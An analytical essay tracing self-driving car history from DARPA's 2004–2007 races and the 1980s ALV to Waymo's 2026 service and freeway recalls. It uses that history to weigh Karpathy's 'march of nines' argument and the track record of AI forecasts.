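Fifteen vehicles started on March 13, 2004, and none got far. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, a converted Hummer, went farthest. After about 7.4 miles (7.5 in one of DARPA's later accounts), it misjudged a sharp bend by six inches and ran aground, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. Rubber from its spinning tires then caught fire near the engine. Thomas Strat, the event's deputy program manager at DARPA, still called the performances "extremely impressive" in Route Fifty's *Robot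 racers* (2004). He had an interest in saying so, but he also noted that the course became much harder after the first five miles.

DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. It received 195 applications and used videos, site visits and a qualifying event to choose 23 finalists. The finalists received the exact route two hours before they started the 132-mile course on October 8, 2005. Five finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph (31 km/h). All but one of the finalists traveled farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

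Going from about 5 percent of a course to five finishers in 19 months is a large improvement, though the distances don't measure progress exactly because the courses were different. DARPA attributed the improvement mainly to software, since every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing.

Stanley was also about six times as fast as the ALV had been in its best cross-country trials. But the ALV had chosen its own path across open country, while DARPA gave Stanley a route to follow along roads and trails, with speed limits for each section. Staff followed each robot in a vehicle and could stop it by radio. After the race, DARPA wrote that driving safely in all environments "remains a challenge", particularly around people in cities.

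The races were another demanding application with a fixed date, like Cooper's "technology pull", but they differed from the ALV in who bore the risk. Martin Marietta was the only company building the ALV, so it avoided experimental parts that might fail in public. When all 15 entrants failed in the 2004 race, DARPA ran it again. DARPA spent about $9.8 million on the 2005 event, including the prize, compared with more than $13 million on the first phase of the ALV. The teams paid for their own vehicles, so the total cost of the research was higher than DARPA's spending.

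### Traffic in 2007

The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a former Air Force base in California. Driving at up to 30 mph, vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at intersections and obey California's driving rules. DARPA added 30 cars with professional drivers. Teams received the road map two days before the race and their list of destinations five minutes before they started.

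Six of the eleven finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, about 19 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009). An older DARPA page has Junior crossing the line a minute before Boss, while the current page has Boss first by 19 minutes. The vehicles started one at a time, so the first to cross the line was not necessarily the fastest.

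| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None | About 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, four within ten hours | Stanley, 6 h 53 min |
| November 2007 | 52 miles of streets with traffic | 11 | 6, three with human help | Boss, just over 4 h |

Boss's software used special recovery routines 17 times, usually so briefly that an observer wouldn't have noticed. Twice Boss misidentified an empty lane as blocked by traffic, made a U-turn and drove two unnecessary miles. On a closed course, this added a few minutes. In the same race, the Cornell and MIT vehicles collided at low speed, and officials stopped another entrant just before it drove into a building.

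A race like this is better evidence than a developer's own demonstration. DARPA chose the course, every team faced similar conditions, and nobody could adjust a vehicle to one familiar road as Martin Marietta had. But DARPA left out much of ordinary driving. Urmson and colleagues listed pedestrians, traffic lights, aggressive drivers and bumper-to-bumper traffic among the things Boss never encountered. Navigation was also easier because DARPA supplied closely spaced route points and teams could use high-precision GPS, as *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) notes.

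Boss also drove too little to show that it was safe enough to carry the public, and more realistic streets would not have changed that. If a vehicle has a constant chance *p* of a serious failure in each kilometer, its chance of driving *n* kilometers without one is roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. Boss drove a little over 3,000 km in testing and development. Even with no serious failures, that distance could have shown with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one per 1,000 km. A car carrying the public would need a far lower rate, and showing that would take far more driving.

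### How much came from the ALV?

*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) credits the races with starting modern self-driving research. As an example of how they led to companies, it cites Kyle Vogt of MIT's team, who co-founded the driverless-taxi company Cruise. The link between the ALV and the races is less clear, and it matters for the essayist Gwern Branwen's view that the project's benefits came late.

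Some people worked on both the 1980s vehicles and the later DARPA challenges. William "Red" Whittaker's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon supplied Terregator and was to convert the Navlab van, and he led the team that built Boss. Martial Hebert, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, spent time in Denver with the ALV engineers. Two decades later he was a co-author of Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues' *Autonomous driving in urban environments*, a technical account of Boss. Chris Urmson, Boss's director of technology, also worked at Carnegie Mellon, Navlab's university, but that links him only indirectly to the ALV. Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team formed only in July 2004, from students, faculty, alumni and sponsors' employees, so its link to the ALV was indirect at most.

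The methods had changed much more. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* reports that Carnegie Mellon mapped about 50,000 square miles around the course for the 2004 race, and that human experts helped plan a safe route. Boss combined 17 laser, radar and GPS sensors to track other vehicles and locate itself on a detailed map. Its builders wrote in *Autonomous driving in urban environments* that they had developed the system "from the ground up" for its race. The ALV had also combined sensors and used a digital map, so some of the general approach survived, but there is little sign that its software did.

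Researchers outside the winning teams did most of the later work on ALVINN's approach. A later DARPA project, DAVE, trained a small off-road robot in a similar way, but the robot couldn't go far without crashing. The chip company NVIDIA then used the approach for PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* calls the method "similar" to Pomerleau's, which is a weaker claim than saying it came directly from his.

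DARPA supported autonomous driving across the whole period, but not through one continuous program. The agency funded the ALV and the Navlab, and its later program for unmanned ground vehicles paid for Navlab II. It gave the race teams no research funding in 2004 and 2005, and Stanford relied on sponsors including Volkswagen and a venture capital firm. DARPA resumed some research funding for the 2007 race.

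The German work is the main reason to doubt that the ALV was necessary. Ernst Dickmanns led the independent Munich team whose Mercedes van reached 100 km/h on the autobahn. Pomerleau pointed out that the team's system had lost some generality because it concentrated on highways. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* reports that Mercedes-Benz later used an extension of the team's lane-following methods in its cars. Camera-based road following would therefore probably have developed without the ALV. It is harder to argue that the races were unnecessary, because Dickmanns's vehicles did not bring dozens of competing teams into the field.

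## Missed self-driving dates and the argument from precedent

Boss's drive in 2007 was a demonstration, in which a vehicle completed a course once with staff ready to stop it. A driverless service is harder because the vehicle has to carry the public day after day with nobody at the wheel, though the operator still chooses the streets, hours and weather. Driving anywhere is harder still because the vehicle must handle any road that a competent person could.

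Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. No company has reached the third milestone. Forecasters often left it unclear which of the three milestones they meant, and the choice affects how accurate their forecasts look.

| Forecast | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5 team, 1995: fully autonomous driving between 2005 and 2015 | Unclear | Missed for a public service; demonstrated in staged traffic in 2007 |
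| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Unclear | Right for selected riders with a safety driver in 2017; about three years early for a driverless service |
| Dean Pomerleau, 2015: commercial vehicles probably five or ten years away | Driverless service | Right, at the early end |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015: his 11-year-old son should not need a driver's license at 16 | Close to driving anywhere | Missed |
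| Ford, 2016: fully autonomous cars in large numbers for ride-hailing by 2021 | Driverless service | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Demonstration | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Driverless service | Missed; Tesla was running only a small pilot in 2025 |

The table paraphrases the statements by Brin, Urmson, Ford and Musk as people usually repeat them, so the scores are rough. Urmson was also describing a goal more than making a prediction. A weakness of the 1995 entry is that it relies on what Pomerleau recalled 20 years later.

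Some people underestimated self-driving cars. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. Three years later, the self-driving car Boss was merging and taking turns at intersections among professional drivers. Levy and Murnane misjudged the difficulty, but they had not predicted a date. They were closer to right about ordinary city streets, where a public driverless service was still 16 years away when they wrote.

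### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In the company's own analysis, they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse.

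The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203. Chance would usually move a count of 64 by no more than 16 or so in either direction, so it can't explain the gap. Differences in the roads or the kinds of crash counted could still explain part of it.

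Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions. He also objected to calling the service autonomous, because remote staff help the cars when they have problems.

Freeways have been Waymo's weak point. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, then stopped them nationwide after cars entered construction zones in May 2026. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles over the fault, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

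The corrections did not work. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again paused freeway rides in all its markets. The company said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

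Waymo issued two more recalls on November 30, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eleven such incidents between October 1 and November 9. Waymo has no final repair for that fault, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with a software change.

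Waymo has clearly reached the second milestone, and its service is too large to be called an experiment. But it got there by choosing where to drive, and in 2026 it had to withdraw twice from a type of road that human drivers use every day. The technology has been achieved if the goal was a public driverless service, but not if it was a car that makes a driver's license unnecessary.

### Was the ALV a delayed success?

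Waymo's success is the main reason to reconsider the ALV. Gwern reconsidered it in *ARPA and SCI*, a 2018 review of a history of Strategic Computing. He listed the program's vehicles under "Important failures" and called them "useless" because they were expensive, slow and easily confused by small changes in the road or scenery. But he also considered them direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, which he credited with starting the self-driving boom, so he called them a "potential success albeit delayed."

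He hedged both steps of this argument. Waymo would not exist without the Grand Challenge "as far as I can tell", and it "seems possible" that the earlier vehicles had encouraged DARPA to hold the Challenge. The second step is weaker because, as the history of the races showed, little of the software carried over from the earlier period, though some people worked in both.

Gwern attributed the delay to 1980s AI having far too little computing power and lacking methods that could have used more. His main example was expert systems, which were built from hand-written rules and did not improve much when run on later, faster computers. Neural networks do improve with more computing power and data, and he argued that they now cope with the shadows and dirty pavement that defeated the ALV.

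He also cited Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law describes a common pattern but doesn't specify how long the long run is or which technologies will follow the pattern.

Gwern's account is broadly right about methods but too sweeping about the 1980s. He wrote that the vehicles could not process more than monochrome images in real time, but the ALV found roads by their color from its first demonstration. He also wrote that none of what deep learning now does was possible then, but ALVINN steered a van with a small neural network in 1988. It is fairer to say that a suitable kind of method existed, but nobody had the computing power or data to extend it beyond following a road.

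Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the book Gwern was reviewing, gives more weight to how the program's parts fitted together. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its funding. Roland concluded that the program "failed for want of connection", meaning that its managers developed some good components but could not combine them into a working system. They tried at least eight management schemes in a decade, and none lasted long.

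Roland contrasted this with Apollo. NASA could plan the spacecraft as a whole because the components already existed or were within reach, while Strategic Computing's managers were trying to schedule the assembly of components that researchers still had to invent. He judged Robert Kahn more realistic than Robert Cooper because the state of the technology determined which applications were possible.

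Gwern thought the changes of manager and the political interference made little difference, because the AI part of the program could not have worked anyway. Roland and Shiman's explanation nearly agrees with this for the ALV. They also found that slow progress in vision ruled out the vehicle's ambitious goals, and better coordination could not have supplied a vision system that nobody had. Carnegie Mellon is a rough test, because its researchers, programs and van were all in one place. It had fewer connection problems than Martin Marietta but still did not produce a generally capable vehicle. This suggests that vision was the main obstacle, although poor coordination wasted time and money.

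If the obstacle was the technology, though, it is harder to credit the ALV with what came later. Gwern compared the program to the steam engine, which an inventor in antiquity could build before conditions were right for steam trains. By the same reasoning, driverless cars would have arrived when computers, sensors and neural networks were good enough, with or without the ALV. The independent German work on road following supports this view. The ALV could still have brought driverless cars forward by a few years, by training people or by keeping DARPA interested, but nobody has measured such an effect.

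Another risk is that, without a time limit, supporters can call any failure a delay. In 2000, the ALV would have looked like a plain failure, and all that has changed since is what other people built. Gwern applied the idea selectively. He described superconducting Josephson junctions, another technology of the period, as dead and gallium arsenide chips as confined to a small niche, but he could sort them this way only because he was writing decades later.

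An early project should therefore count as a "delayed success" only if there is a causal path from it to the later result, and the result would have come later, or worked less well, without it. The ALV partly meets the first condition, but there is very little evidence that it meets the second.

Even a real contribution is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 2020 instead of 1990 is worth about 23 percent as much. The original customer also wanted an Army reconnaissance vehicle in the 1990s rather than a taxi in Phoenix. For anyone deciding in 1983 whether to rely on the schedule, a 30-year delay was a failure even though the technology eventually worked.

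### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has used this history to argue that AI agents will also take longer than people expect. He made the case in October 2025 in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He began with Carnegie Mellon's 1986 vehicle, then described riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from what became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

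His explanation for the wait that followed is a "march of nines." A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. Each nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and Karpathy argued that each takes about the same amount of work. If *w* is the work for one nine, then

work = *w* × log₁₀(old failure rate ÷ new failure rate)

Patel's rough figure for human drivers was one mistake every 400,000 miles. A demonstration car that makes one serious mistake every 10 miles would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of 40,000, or about 4.6 nines, to match them. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, the car would need roughly 8 to 12 more years after a demonstration that already looked good.

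This fits the history fairly well. It explains why the ALV could pass its early tests without being close to passing the later ones, and why the 98 percent figure from the 1995 trip across the United States was less impressive than it sounds. But it is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience. Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, and equal work need not mean equal time, since a company that adds engineers, data or computing power could get through each nine faster than the last.

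Karpathy also said that self-driving had not yet arrived. He used the term to mean self-driving cars so widespread that people no longer need licenses. He said Waymo had very few cars, lost money on them and relied on remote staff, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of its system. Waymo's fleet has since grown from about 2,000 vehicles to more than 4,000.

He thought professional programming needed many nines too, because a mistake in important code can expose the personal data of millions of people. He expected that making agents that work properly would take about a decade.

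### Does the precedent apply to AI agents?

One of Patel's several objections was that a driving error can kill someone, while many software errors have minor consequences. A programmer can test a program and discard it if it fails, but a car can't retry an intersection. Karpathy accepted this for casual programming, but not for code that other people depend on.

Patel also pointed out that self-driving engineers spent many of those years building basic perception and common sense. He argued that today's large models already have much of both, so moving them into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models had as much of this ability as Patel supposed. But when Patel added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.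 This is a large concession because much of the delay since 2014 has involved fleets, streets, weather and regulators.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the comparison more directly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought Waymo already worked very well and that its costs would come down. He also saw no reason to expect AI to advance from 2025 to 2035 at the pace of the previous decade, because much more money was going into it and AI was already speeding up its own development.

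Part of the disagreement is over what an agent is. Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern whom a company could hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that he preferred a different definition, by which he had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The same confusion occurs with self-driving, where one person counts useful limited systems and another waits for a general replacement.

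Agents have improved quickly since the interview. The research organization METR estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with an 80 percent success rate. Most forecasters expected this "time horizon" to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached that length in April, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

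The result bears on Karpathy's argument even though an 80 percent success rate is less than one nine. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *r* of a fatal mistake per hour of task length. Its chance of finishing a task of *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). If it succeeds 80 percent of the time at three hours, *r* is about 0.074. The same agent would reach 90 percent on tasks of about 85 minutes, and 99 percent on tasks of about 8 minutes. Making the horizon ten times longer requires making *r* ten times smaller, which adds one nine to the success rate on a task of fixed length.

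So longer time horizons are progress along Karpathy's march rather than a way to avoid it. They also show how far agents are from doing unchecked work that must be right 99.9 percent of the time. The figures are only a guide, because real agents don't fail at a constant rate and some notice and correct their own mistakes.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

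Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

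This is strong evidence against a general rule that AI arrives later than forecast. It is weaker evidence against Karpathy's narrower point, because most of these forecasts were about test scores and revenue, not whether a system can work unsupervised where mistakes have serious consequences. Todd had also expected little effect on employment or the wider economy by now, and he counts that forecast as correct.

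Forecasts of very fast progress have been less accurate. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking human abilities within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They had predicted a score of 85 percent on one test of programming skill by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. AI therefore progressed more slowly than this scenario predicted, but faster than most experts expected over much the same period.

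A different choice of forecasts gives a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve public predictions that its compilers call the "loudest". Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would become obsolete and Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a low score is unsurprising.

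The self-driving forecasts in the table have the same problem. If someone picked five forecasts at random and all five missed, the true miss rate would be at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But people remember Musk's and Ford's dates because they were wrong, so that calculation doesn't apply to them. The forecasts also aren't independent, so seven of them are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to seven. They concern one technology, and most come from a few years when companies were competing for investors and engineers, who would all have heard the same optimistic claims.

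To estimate how often AI milestones arrive later than forecast, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts by a fixed rule before knowing the results, include the dull and pessimistic ones, and define each milestone in advance. The missed self-driving dates can still show how a particular mistake happens, such as taking a good demonstration for a nearly finished product, but they don't justify adding a standard number of years to somebody else's forecast.
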